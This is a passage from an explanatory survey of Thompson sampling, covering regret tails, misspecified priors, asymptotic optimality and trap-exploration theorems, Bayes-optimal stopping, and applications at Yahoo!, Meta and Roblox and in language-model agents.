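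Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, simulated the effect of assuming too little noise. The two arms had average rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and each run lasted 500 rounds. Always choosing the better arm would earn 400 on average, and always choosing the worse one would earn 100. Over 5,000 runs, Thompson sampling earned an average of 390 with an assumed standard deviation of 0.8, and 351 with an assumed standard deviation of 0.1. At the smaller assumed values, a visible cluster of runs earned close to 100. The shortfall of 49 at 0.1 is the same as if about 16% of runs had chosen the worse arm every round and the rest had always chosen the better one.

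Assuming too much noise isn't always safe either. For problems where rewards depend on many shared features, *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) gives examples in which assuming either too much or too little noise makes regret grow linearly for a number of rounds that is exponential in the number of features.

*Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* (2021) shows that the rule is insensitive to such errors in one case, when the gap between the arms is very small, of order 1/√T. With a million rounds, the gap would be about 0.001, so the learner could lose at most about 1,000.

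The errors discussed so far concern noise. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) considers a learner with two hypotheses about average rewards, both of which may be false. In one example, a firm chooses between a high and a low price. Suppose the high price earns 5 on average and the low price 6, with noise of variance 1.

- One hypothesis predicts 5 and 4 for the high and low prices, and the other predicts 3 and 6. Sales at each price support the hypothesis that recommends it. The firm settles on one price for good, and chance decides whether it is the right one.
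- One hypothesis predicts 8 and 6, and the other predicts 5 and 7. Each is too optimistic about the price it recommends, so sales at that price favour its rival. The firm switches between the prices forever.

In the first case, regret grows linearly in the runs that settle on the high price. In the second, it grows linearly in every run, and more data do not help because none of the learner's hypotheses is accurate. Dai and colleagues also describe a third pattern, in which one hypothesis fits better at both prices and the learner settles on it. The firm then does well if that hypothesis recommends the better price.

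### Paying for a lighter tail

An algorithm is more likely to recover from a bad start if it tries the neglected arm more often. Fan and Glynn change an upper-confidence rule so that it counts 1+b plays of an arm as one. With bell-curve rewards, the probability that regret exceeds x then falls like x^(−(1+b)), and the average regret is 1+b times as large. With b = 1, the average regret in the million-round problem rises from about 276 to 553, while the chance of losing nearly everything drops from the order of one in a million to one in a trillion. Setting b = 1 also keeps average regret logarithmic even if the true variance is up to twice the assumed variance.

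This increase in average regret is the smallest possible. If the chance of a linear loss falls at least as fast as T^(−(1+b)) in every problem of a given class, the average regret must be at least 1+b times the Lai–Robbins figure. For Thompson sampling with normally distributed rewards, Fan and Glynn's result on variance suggests that assuming twice the true variance would have an equivalent effect, giving a tail of about 1/x² and roughly double the regret.

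Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, reach the same tradeoff between average regret and the risk of a very large loss with a different rule, which can be used without knowing how noisy the rewards are. The rule forces at least g(T) plays of every arm by round T and otherwise plays the arm that looks best, with an optional bonus. For two arms with bell-curve rewards, average regret is at most g(T) × Δ plus a constant, and the chance of a linear loss falls like e^(−Δ²g(T)/2σ²), where σ² is the variance. With 2,763 forced plays, these formulas give an average regret of about 276 and a one-in-a-million chance of a linear loss, as before. Each further 461 forced plays add 46 to average regret and make a linear loss ten times less likely.

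The number of forced plays must grow faster than ln T, so this tail eventually falls faster than any power of T, but that can take a very large number of rounds. If g(T) is (ln T)², the rule forces only 191 plays in a million rounds, and with a gap of 0.1 the formula gives a chance of 0.38. The chance does not drop below 1/T until T exceeds e^200, or about 10^87. A designer who expects small gaps therefore needs a larger schedule and has to accept the regret it brings.

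Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that if a rule's average regret over T rounds grows more slowly than every power of T in each fixed problem, its worst-case chance of a linear loss cannot fall exponentially with any power of T. This applies even to rules that do not quite reach the Lai–Robbins bound. They therefore propose a rule with higher average regret, of order √(T ln T), which multiplies the usual upper-confidence bonus by √(T/n), where n is the number of times the arm has been played. In a million-round run, the bonus is 100 times the usual size after 100 plays and ten times after 10,000. With this rule, the chance of a linear loss falls exponentially with √T.

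Their simulations also show a drawback, since a version of the new rule that doesn't require the length of the run in advance earned 392 with a small bonus but only 360 with a bonus eight times larger. Thompson sampling did better as its assumed noise rose over the same range. A later paper, *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023), derives the best possible tail for each level of average regret. It finds that knowing the length of the run, T, in advance can make the tail much lighter in a given problem. For example, if the designer allows average regret of order T^(1/3), the chance of losing more than 1,000 in a million rounds is about e^(−100) when T is known and e^(−10) when it isn't, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

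Feel-good Thompson sampling, a variant of Thompson sampling, has a guarantee of this kind. It gives extra weight to hypotheses that predict a high best reward, which counteracts undue pessimism about the best arm. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2026) proves that, with suitable settings, its regret stays below a bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1−δ. Greater confidence adds only a term proportional to √T × ln(1/δ). For a failure probability of one in a thousand, ln(1/δ) is 6.9, whereas applying Markov's inequality to a bound on average regret would multiply the whole bound by 1,000.

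A less ambitious goal also helps. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) measures losses only against a reward that the user considers good enough. Its procedure has a light tail by that measure, even when one of the steps is ordinary Thompson sampling. The learner may still settle on the second-best arm, but this does not count as a loss if that arm is good enough.

### Why this danger differs from death

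A stuck run in the million-round problem loses 0.1 per round, so after 1,000 rounds on the wrong arm it has lost 100. The better arm is still available, so the learner, or someone supervising it, can end the losses at any time by trying that arm again.

The same remedy does harm when an action can be fatal. Forcing 1,000 extra plays of each arm in the bandit problem with a gap of 0.1 adds about 100 to the regret and makes a stuck run about 150 times less likely. But in the earlier example, a single forced play of the untried action kills the learner with probability 0.9.

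## Theorems about environments where mistakes cannot be undone

Outside bandit problems, an action can change what the learner can do later. A fatal action is the extreme case, but an action may also move the learner, use up a resource or close off an option. Each hypothesis then describes a complete environment, and the best response to it is a policy, which specifies an action for every possible history. The most general results allow the learner to consider every environment that a computer program could simulate.

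### Thompson sampling with longer plans

Leike and colleagues adapted Thompson sampling to this setting. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. As in the episodic version, the learner draws one environment from the posterior and follows the best policy for it. With no episodes here, it keeps that policy for one effective horizon, then draws again.

The effective horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry less than a small threshold share of the total weight. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before and the threshold is 1%, the horizon is 459 steps. The threshold shrinks over time, so the horizon grows and the learner follows each plan for longer.

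The learner commits to a plan because some discoveries take many steps. Suppose a corridor is ten steps long, turning back means starting again, and the learner assigns a probability of 0.1 to there being a reward at the end. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, it would have to draw the favourable one ten times in a row to reach the end, which has a probability of one in 10 billion. If it instead draws one hypothesis and follows the resulting plan throughout, it reaches the end with probability 0.1.

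### A guarantee without a deadline

Leike and colleagues prove that this rule is asymptotically optimal in mean. In every environment to which the prior gives a positive probability, the expected gap between the value of the best policy from the learner's present situation and the value of the learner's own policy tends to zero. A policy's value is its expected discounted reward from now on, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. The theorem holds for an infinite list of environments and any way of discounting, but it gives no rate of convergence, so the gap could stay large for a billion steps.

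Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains the result by sorting hypotheses into three groups. The first group contains hypotheses whose best policies also do well in the true environment. Hypotheses in the second group are too optimistic, and they lose probability when the learner follows their policies and earns less than the hypotheses predict. Hypotheses in the third group are too pessimistic. Following their policies may never expose the error, but they lose probability whenever the learner draws a hypothesis from the first group and earns more than the pessimistic ones predict.

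Chance makes these comparisons less reliable when rewards are random, so the published proof uses a different argument. The posterior probabilities eventually converge. From then on, any hypothesis that keeps some probability must nearly match the true environment in its predictions of what follows from the learner's own behaviour. Because the learner might draw any of these hypotheses and follow its best policy, they must also nearly match the true environment in their predictions for those policies.

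Suppose the best policy in the true environment is worth 0.80. The learner draws a hypothesis and follows the policy that is best under it. Suppose also that, for each of these two policies, the value under the hypothesis is within 0.01 of the true value. Then the truly best policy is worth at least 0.79 under the hypothesis. The learner's policy is worth at least as much under the hypothesis, so its true value is at least 0.78.

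### Why a learner in a trap counts as optimal

The three-group explanation assumes that a learner that gets a low reward can go back to what worked before. Optimism about unknown actions then works well, because the learner soon discovers any error. It fails badly where there are traps, because the low reward that refutes an optimistic hypothesis may be permanent. A safer principle would be optimism where mistakes are easy to discover and correct, and pessimism elsewhere.

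A learner can fail in this way and still be asymptotically optimal, because the gap compares it with the best policy from its present situation, even if that situation is bad. Leike's thesis gives an example with two environments. In one, choosing action A at the first step gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and choosing action B gives 0. In the other, the actions are swapped. A learner that chooses wrongly earns nothing from then on, but neither would any other policy in its place, so its gap is zero while its regret grows by 1 at every step. No rule can avoid growing regret in both environments, because a learner that chooses A with probability p has an expected regret of 1−p per step in the first and p per step in the second.

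Leike and colleagues acknowledge that asymptotic optimality gives a learner no reason to avoid traps and even requires it to explore them all, in case one contains a large reward. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) had already noted in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that their definitions count a learner in an inescapable "hell" as optimal, which seemed unavoidable to them. In his thesis, Leike concludes, in a wording suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, that an agent either falls into a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

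### Environments that allow recovery

To prove a result about regret, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable. The definition compares two learners, one that has followed the best policy from the start and one that has followed some other policy. At step t, both switch to the best policy. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t onwards tends to zero as t grows, whatever policy the second learner followed before.

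This condition is stricter than it sounds, because the loss from a mistake must shrink over time. Suppose the worst mistake leaves the learner without reward for 100 steps, after which it earns 1 per step again. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, those 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight of all steps from the mistake onward. That share is the same however late the mistake comes, so the environment does not meet the condition.

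A learner that becomes more patient can satisfy the condition. Leike and colleagues suggest weighting step t by e^(−√t)/√t. The same 100 steps carry about 39% of the remaining weight at step 10,000, 5% at step 1,000,000 and 0.5% at step 100 million. An ordinary bandit problem is recoverable under either scheme, because playing an arm never changes the learner's situation.

In a recoverable environment, any rule that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, so its average regret per step tends to zero. This result requires that the weights be positive and never increase, and that the horizon grow more slowly than the number of steps. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret under these conditions. This result also gives no rate at which the average regret falls. A regret of T/ln(ln T) would be sublinear but would reach about 380,000 over a million steps, compared with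 an unavoidable regret of only 34 in the bandit problem with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4.

Without recoverability, even a learner that knows the true environment can have linear regret, because it discounts the future. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the learner must choose between a reward of 1 per step for ten steps with nothing afterwards, and 0.5 per step forever. The weighted average reward is 0.65 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so the learner takes the first. After a million steps, it has earned 10 instead of 500,000.

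Mistakes that can be undone, but only after many steps, also weaken the possible guarantees. For environments with S states, A actions and a way back from every state, Leike and colleagues cite a lower bound of order √(DSAT) on worst-case regret over T steps. Here D is the average number of steps it takes to travel between the two most distant states. With 10 states and 2 actions, the bound over a million steps is about 14,000 if D is 10 and 141,000 if D is 1,000, ignoring constant factors. A trap is the extreme case, because there is no way back from it.

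### Three versions of optimality

Lattimore and Hutter introduced a strong and a weak version of asymptotic optimality, which differ from the version "in mean".

| Version | What must tend to zero | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap itself, with probability 1 | Inq achieves it; Thompson sampling does not |
| In mean | The gap averaged over runs | Thompson sampling achieves it |
| Weak | The gap averaged over time within a run, with probability 1 | BayesExp achieves it; unproved for Thompson sampling |

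Inq and BayesExp are theoretical agents that explore according to how much they expect to learn. Both results in the table require limits on how far ahead the agent looks.

These definitions differ on a bandit with one arm that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0. A learner that plays the bad arm in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 mistakes in the first million rounds, so it is weakly optimal. It isn't optimal in the other two senses, because the gap in each of those rounds is at least a fixed amount. If the learner instead plays the bad arm in round n with probability 1/n, it never stops making mistakes but still meets all three definitions, because the gap is an expected loss and the chance of a mistake in round n shrinks to zero.

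Thompson sampling fails the strong version because it commits to plans. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the learner earns a reward of 0.5 per step by staying where it is. Two unrewarded steps in a row would take it to a place where every step earns 1, but only once the route opens, which may happen at some unknown time. The learner must keep checking because the route could have opened since its last check. Suppose it never opens. After the first unrewarded step of each check, the best policy would turn back, but the learner continues with its plan. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the learner's value at that moment is at least 0.045 below the best policy's, and this happens infinitely often.

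It is less clear whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Leike and colleagues left the question open in a 2016 paper, and Leike left it open again in a thesis later that year. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but they cite only the 2016 paper, which does not prove it. No one seems to have proved it since, and the missing proof matters for Cohen and colleagues' theorem about destruction.

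### Trying everything

Cohen and colleagues prove a formal version of the remark about exploring every trap. They assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action has a value approaching 1. The learner may sometimes receive the maximum reward, but it can't keep receiving nearly maximal rewards forever.

Their main step is the Try Everything lemma. It applies to any plan that a program could carry out, any number of steps, and any situation that keeps recurring and that a program could recognise. With probability 1, a strongly optimal learner infinitely often starts from that situation and follows the plan for that many steps.

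To see why, suppose that a learner could always press a red button, but presses it seven times and then never again. A second environment is identical except that the eighth press brings maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this environment too, so a strongly optimal learner must eventually do well in it. But the learner never presses the button an eighth time, so it has the same experience in both environments. Because the first environment has no heaven, the learner's value stays clearly below 1 in both. The best policy in the second environment would press the button again and have a value of 1. The learner's value never approaches this, which contradicts strong optimality.

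The same argument works for any number of presses, so the learner must keep pressing forever. The proof extends this to longer plans one step at a time. If the learner begins a plan infinitely often but almost never takes the last step, the reward in the second environment comes just after that step.

Suppose one of these plans destroys the learner with probability 0.001 each time. The chance of surviving is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005% after 10,000, and it tends to zero because the attempts never stop. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, either the learner is destroyed or its destruction becomes "inaccessible". This means that there is no longer a recurring, recognisable situation from which some plan of fixed length would destroy the learner with at least some fixed probability. They call such a learner incapacitated, arguing that even a pen gives a person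 the means of self-destruction, so an advanced agent without any such means must have lost much of its capacity. The theorem also holds for any other event, including harmless ones.

The weak version of the theorem covers fewer dangers, because a weakly optimal learner has to try everything only in situations that take up a lasting share of its time, such as one that arises every hundred steps. It can forever ignore an opportunity that arises only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, since even a large shortfall at those steps doesn't affect the long-run average. A strongly optimal learner has to explore those rare situations too, including any fatal ones.

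### Does this apply to Thompson sampling?

If Thompson sampling is not weakly optimal, neither version of the theorem covers it. But optimality in mean, which Leike and colleagues proved, is enough for the same conclusion when the learner can always take the dangerous action. Suppose there were a 1% chance that the learner would press the red button seven times and then never again. It would have the same chance of doing so in the environment where the eighth press brings lasting reward. Every late step in that environment would then have about a 1% chance of a large gap, so the expected gap could not tend to zero, as optimality in mean requires.

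Until the eighth press, the hypothesis that the eighth press brings lasting reward makes the same predictions as the truth. No evidence can therefore lower its probability relative to the truth's, so the learner always has some minimum chance of drawing it. If each press also has a fixed chance of being fatal, the learner eventually dies with probability 1.

Researchers still use asymptotic optimality as a goal. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves a slightly relaxed version for an agent that predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling its environment. In this version, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value must eventually stay below some chosen ε. The red-button argument still applies if the agent's usual value is more than ε below the maximum. With ε = 0.05, an agent that earns 0.9 per step would have to keep pressing the button, because lasting maximum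 reward would raise its value by 0.1, which is more than ε.

### Finite lives and narrower beliefs

All of these results concern what happens eventually. As Leike's thesis points out, asymptotic optimality places no requirement on any finite number of steps, so a learner could refuse every risk for a billion steps and still be asymptotically optimal. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular learner will die within a normal lifetime.

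How long a Thompson sampling learner survives depends on its prior, so a short life protects it only if the prior gives little probability to hypotheses that recommend the dangerous action. Suppose each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of picking such a hypothesis. If the learner draws every 459 steps and each step takes a second, it tries the action about once every 15 years. If one try in a thousand is fatal, it survives for about 15,000 years on average. In the earlier fatal case, the favourable hypothesis had a probability of 0.1, and 79% of learners were dead after 20 rounds.

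The proof also needs the learner to consider a very broad set of hypotheses. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something wonderful. A learner that considers only ordinary physics has no hypothesis under which jumping is best, so Thompson sampling would never make it jump.

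A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the result, argues that people can do well without such exhaustive exploration because they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. The post's author replies that people are only fairly sure of this, and that people with more realistic doubts must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

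The reply is convincing for a new drug or an untested machine, where reasonable hypotheses disagree about whether an action is safe. But it supports a weaker claim than the theorem. The theorem's proof requires the learner to take seriously a world in which the eighth press of a button brings bliss for no reason. Narrow beliefs also have a drawback, since Leike and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds if the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses.

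Finally, the danger must persist. Suppose a robot's first trip down a staircase has a 10% chance of wrecking it, and engineers halve that chance after every safe trip. The robot then has an 81% chance of surviving forever, even if it never stops using the stairs. If it has no other way to destroy itself, it counts as incapacitated under Cohen and colleagues' definition, though it has lost no useful ability. The theorem's second outcome therefore includes some harmless cases, for which "incapacitated" is too strong a word.

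### When the Bayes-optimal learner stops exploring

The Bayes-optimal policy can avoid this outcome because it may stop exploring. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. Leike's thesis reports that Orseau called this the "good enough effect". The agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

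In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 unless and until it switches, at an unknown step, to paying 1 forever. The learner assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never happening and 1/4 to it having already happened at the first step, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later steps. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

If the learner tries the second action once at the start, and keeps it only if it earns a reward, the value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. Never trying it has a value of 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal learner explores early. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and earns 0. The probability that the switch never happens is then 102/103. Another try at any later step has a value of at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 = 0.455, which is less than 0.5. Playing the first action doesn't change these beliefs,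 so the learner never explores again. By the same calculation, it also stops exploring after a failure as early as step 9.

If the switch happens at step 1,000, this learner permanently misses half of the available reward. Thompson sampling would eventually discover the switch. After a failure at step 100, the chance that each draw is a hypothesis under which the switch has since happened rises towards 1/103, so it keeps returning to the second action. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, given the consequences of continuing.

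However, the Bayes-optimal learner is only as cautious as its prior makes it. Leike's thesis shows this with a "dogmatic" prior, which can be built around any computable policy. Each environment has a twin that behaves identically while the learner follows the policy but pays 0 forever once the learner departs from it. The twins have a total probability of 0.99 and the originals 0.01. While the learner follows the policy, its observations cannot distinguish a twin from its original, so these totals never change. Departing has an expected value of at most 0.01, so the learner follows the policy whenever the policy's expected value is higher than that.

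The policy can be very poor. If the task is to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and the policy gets only every third prediction right, a Bayes-optimal learner with the dogmatic prior would still follow it and do worse than someone tossing a coin. The policy could also be reckless, and the learner would then take dangerous actions because it expects departing from the policy to be worse. According to the forum post, almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, so Bayes-optimality alone cannot ensure a sensible balance between learning and safety.

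Recoverability also helps the Bayes-optimal policy. According to Leike's thesis, this policy is strongly optimal if every hypothesis is an environment with finitely many states that the learner can always revisit, and if the learner's horizon keeps growing. The threat of permanent punishment cannot arise in such environments.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Thompson sampling as one way to correct the damage a bad prior does to AIXI. With the dogmatic prior above, Thompson sampling draws an original environment instead of a twin 1% of the time. If the best policy in the original environments differs from the chosen policy at the first action, the learner departs from the chosen policy after about 100 draws on average. As with Garrabrant's wolves, departing from it helps only if the threat is imaginary.

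## Simulations and online services

The theorems leave open how Thompson sampling performs over the number of rounds that a real service runs, with delayed data and approximate posteriors. Chapelle and Li, then at Yahoo!, tested this on simulated bandits, advertisements and news articles in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011). They called the rule "surprisingly unpopular in the literature", and their article helped start the current interest in it.

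### Simulated bandits and late feedback

In Chapelle and Li's simplest tests, there were 10 or 100 arms. The best arm succeeded 50% of the time, and the others all succeeded 40% of the time in some tests and 48% in others. Averaged over 100 runs of each version, Thompson sampling had lower regret than an upper-confidence rule, even though Chapelle and Li had given that rule the bonus that produced the lowest regret of those they tried. Thompson sampling's regret also grew at close to the lowest possible rate. With ten arms and success rates of 50% and 40%, the Lai–Robbins formula gives that rate as about 103 units of regret for each tenfold increase in the number of rounds.

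They also made the rule explore less by narrowing its curves, as if each result had occurred two or four times. This often lowered the average regret, but in some runs the regret became very large. With ten arms, a gap of 0.02 and 10 million rounds, a learner stuck on a worse arm builds up regret of as much as 200,000, while most runs had less than 6,000. Fan and Glynn's later results explain the very large regret in some runs, because a learner that assumes too little noise gives up good arms too soon.

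The most useful simulation for online services tested the effect of delayed feedback. A website usually processes clicks in batches, so the learner makes many choices before it receives any of their results. Chapelle and Li simulated a set of ten items and replaced one with a new item about once every 1,000 rounds. They drew each item's success rate from Beta(4,4), which has an average of 0.5, and ran each rule for a million rounds.

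| Rounds between updates | Upper-confidence regret | Thompson sampling regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 10 | 25,662 | 9,049 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 |

An upper-confidence rule makes the same choice every time until new data arrive. When a new item appears, its bonus is infinite, so the rule shows only that item until the next update. With 1,000 rounds between updates and about one new item per 1,000 rounds, the rule nearly always shows items for which it has no data. The best of ten items has a success rate of about 0.75 on average, so choosing at random would lose roughly 250,000 successes over the run, and the upper-confidence rule lost only slightly fewer.

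Thompson sampling draws new values in every round, even when its probability curves haven't changed. It therefore spreads a batch over several plausible items, so one bad guess doesn't take up the whole batch. Delayed feedback still increases its regret, which was more than six times as high at the longest delay as with no delay.

### Advertisements and news articles

In their advertising test, Chapelle and Li used real advertisements and page visits but simulated the clicks, using a model based on one they had fitted to real clicks. The test covered four days, with about 13,000 visits an hour. For each visit, the learner chose from an average of 1,364 eligible advertisements. It predicted clicks from features of the user, the page and the advertisement, and it updated its model hourly.

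| Rule | Regret (%) |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, with half the usual spread | 3.72 |
| Thompson sampling, standard | 3.81 |
| Upper-confidence, best of three settings | 4.14 |
| ε-greedy, best of three settings | 4.98 |
| Greedy | 5.00 |
| Random choice | 31.95 |

Thompson sampling did best, but the greedy rule was not far behind. Chapelle and Li suggest that the variety of users and pages made the greedy learner try different advertisements anyway. This is the exception described earlier, in which an action that looks poor in most cases still looks best in some. Chapelle and Li give no margins of error, so the difference between 3.72 and 3.81 may be due to chance.

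The figures also show why random exploration barely helped. With ε = 0.02, the ε-greedy rule had a regret of 5.22. Its random choices account for about 0.02 × 31.95 = 0.64 of that. The other 4.58 came from the 98% of choices that were greedy, an average of 4.67 each. The random choices therefore seem to have reduced the average regret of the greedy choices from 5.00 to 4.67, but they added more regret than they removed.

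The news test used records of 34 million visits to Yahoo!'s front page in June 2009. Each visitor had seen an article that the site picked at random from a pool of about 20. This random choice lets an experimenter test a new rule on old data. The experimenter presents each recorded visit to the rule, keeps the visit if the rule picks the article the visitor saw, and discards it otherwise. About one visit in twenty is kept, and the clicks on those visits give a fair estimate of how the rule would have done.

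Updates arrived 10, 30 or 60 minutes late. The upper-confidence rule did well with the shortest delay but got much worse as the delay grew. At 60 minutes, Thompson sampling and a variant that never draws a value below an article's current estimate got significantly more clicks than the other rules. The advantage found in the simulated bandits also appeared in data from real readers, although the rule did not choose the articles they saw.

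### Where the greedy rule has no such help

In their tutorial, Russo and colleagues compare Thompson sampling with the greedy rule on a problem where conditions are the same in every round, so changing conditions cannot lead the greedy rule to try a different arm. They use the three arms from the earlier worked example, with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and run 10,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each rule.

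By the last round, Thompson sampling chose the best arm in the vast majority of runs, and its regret per round was close to zero. The greedy rule's regret per round levelled off well above zero. By the earlier calculation, at least 44% of its runs settle permanently on a wrong arm. Averaged over all runs, this loses at least 0.063 successes per round, or 63 over the 1,000 rounds.

The result doesn't depend on those particular success rates. When Russo and colleagues drew new rates at random for each run, the comparison was much the same, though Thompson sampling's regret was higher at first and lower later than with the fixed rates. Random rates tend to lie further apart, so early mistakes lose more reward but the algorithm detects them sooner.

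Another simulation gave the commuter 184,756 possible routes. Thompson sampling soon found routes close to the quickest, while the greedy rule did not. The ε-greedy rule learned far more slowly than Thompson sampling because a route chosen at random is usually bad, and the commuter learns little about good routes by taking it.

### Use by companies

Russo and colleagues list Adobe, Amazon, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Netflix and Twitter among the companies that have used Thompson sampling. Two papers from 2026 describe recent uses in some detail.

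*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used Thompson sampling to choose among 50 versions of a promotional email. People wrote ten of them, and a language model produced the other 40 by revising human drafts. Meta sent the emails to 5.1 million recipients in three batches, dividing the first batch equally among the versions. In the later batches, each version's share of recipients was its probability of being the best, which is how Thompson proposed to divide patients in 1933.

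The best machine-revised email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one. That gain came from the writing, and splitting recipients equally among the versions would have revealed it too. Lee and colleagues measured what Thompson sampling added by running a simulation with 40 of the versions and 100,000 recipients, using the open rates they had observed. Thompson sampling and the equal split both found a version better than the best human one in every run. But regret per recipient, measured in units of the average human email's open rate, was 0.156 with Thompson sampling and 0.442 with the equal split.

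Nearly all of that 0.156 comes from the first batch, in which the two methods are identical. If the batches are equal in size, the first contributes 0.442/3 = 0.147, and regret in the other two averages only about 0.013 per recipient. At this scale, the rule greatly reduced regret during the test but did not make the test's conclusion more reliable.

How well Thompson sampling performs also depends on the options it is given. Lee and colleagues used a second model to predict which emails would do well, and the email it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50. When the simulated test included only that model's ten highest-ranked emails and the ten human emails, Thompson sampling had a regret of 0.483, compared with 0.488 for an equal split. None of the model's ten beat the best human email, so there was little to gain from exploring them.

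The other paper, *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes from the games platform Roblox, which uses Thompson sampling to choose the thumbnail that advertises a game. It describes a problem with starting every new image at Beta(1,1), which gives the image an estimated success rate of 0.5 when real rates are usually far lower. If the current best image succeeds with 5% of viewers, a draw for the new image beats it about 95% of the time. Results reach the system three to seven hours late, so an untried image can take nearly all of the game's traffic for hours.

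Zhao and colleagues instead choose the new image's prior so that its draw beats the current best image's with a set probability, such as 3% or 10%. In a simulation, they added an arm with a 1% success rate to five arms with rates between 5% and 9%. Over ten batches of 10,000 rounds, the flat prior produced 8,034 successes and the best version of the new method produced 8,798. Most of the difference came from one batch, because the flat prior gave the weak arm about 91% of the rounds in its first batch and so lost 0.91 × 10,000 × 0.08 = 728 successes. A cruder fix, which gave the new arm 3% of the traffic for one batch, produced 8,762.

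Roblox then tested the method on its platform for 20 days, randomly assigning games to the old system or the new one. With the 10% setting, the share of views that led to a reasonably long play session rose by 0.19%. The share of views that went to images other than the eventual winner fell from 64.1% to 50.6%. Roblox adopted the 10% setting, partly because game developers could barely see a 3% share on their charts and thought the system was neglecting their new images.

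The experiment changed two things at once. The old system also discarded all its data on a game's existing images whenever a new one arrived, while the new system kept that data. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from keeping the data. About 72% of the new images went on to win, which fits poorly with the argument that a system should introduce new images cautiously because most are weak. Both systems used Thompson sampling, so the test compared two ways of setting it up and did not compare it with a rival rule.

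### Language models that explore by sampling

Thompson sampling normally needs a mathematical model of the possible rewards. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, replaced that model with written text to apply the rule to tasks described in ordinary language. One language model keeps a summary of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is. A second reads the summary and writes one specific hypothesis that fits it. A third acts as if that hypothesis were true, and the first revises the summary based on what happened.

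The first test used GPT-4o, released in 2024, on a bandit with five arms, one with a success rate of 0.6 and the others with 0.4. The results depended heavily on the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. At temperatures up to 1, the model often generated the hypothesis that favoured whichever arm had the most successes so far, so the agent behaved much like a greedy one. At 1.2, the agent's regret over 100 rounds was lower than that of ordinary Thompson sampling.

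That last result is weaker than it sounds. Arumugam and Griffiths ran the language-model agent only 20 times, and 100 rounds are too few to show the harm of exploring too little. Regret in such a run cannot exceed 20, whereas the Lai–Robbins formula, which describes long runs, gives about 45 for these arms. Arumugam and Griffiths expect the greedy-like versions to have linear regret in longer runs.

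A second task, RiverSwim, rewards persistence. The agent can collect a reward of 0.005 where it starts or try to swim upstream to a reward of 1, but each attempt to move upstream succeeds only 35% of the time. In a river with three positions, the sampling agent failed with GPT-4o but matched the ordinary mathematical version of the method with the stronger model o1-mini. A rival design, which showed a language model its entire history, settled for the small reward in 60% of runs, a familiar failure of greedy learners, and found the best plan in just over 25%. The sampling agent had trouble again in a longer river, where the models planned badly.

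On a customer-service task, the agent had 20 attempts to find the cause of a customer's problem by asking questions or suggesting solutions. GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes and sometimes left out the right one. An agent using exact Bayesian updating could never recover from that omission, and the omission also held back the sampling agent in this test. When the experimenters made sure that the list included the right cause, without identifying it, the sampling agent did far better than the rival designs.

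*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with Thompson sampling in a simulated market. Each round, a seller chooses a product and a price for each of 24 customers without knowing what they want. Three automated sellers compete with it, and half the customers change their preferences partway through. Thompson sampling earned an average of $1,426. The researchers tested 11 language models in 21 configurations, nine of which earned less. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with a high reasoning setting, earned $2,976.

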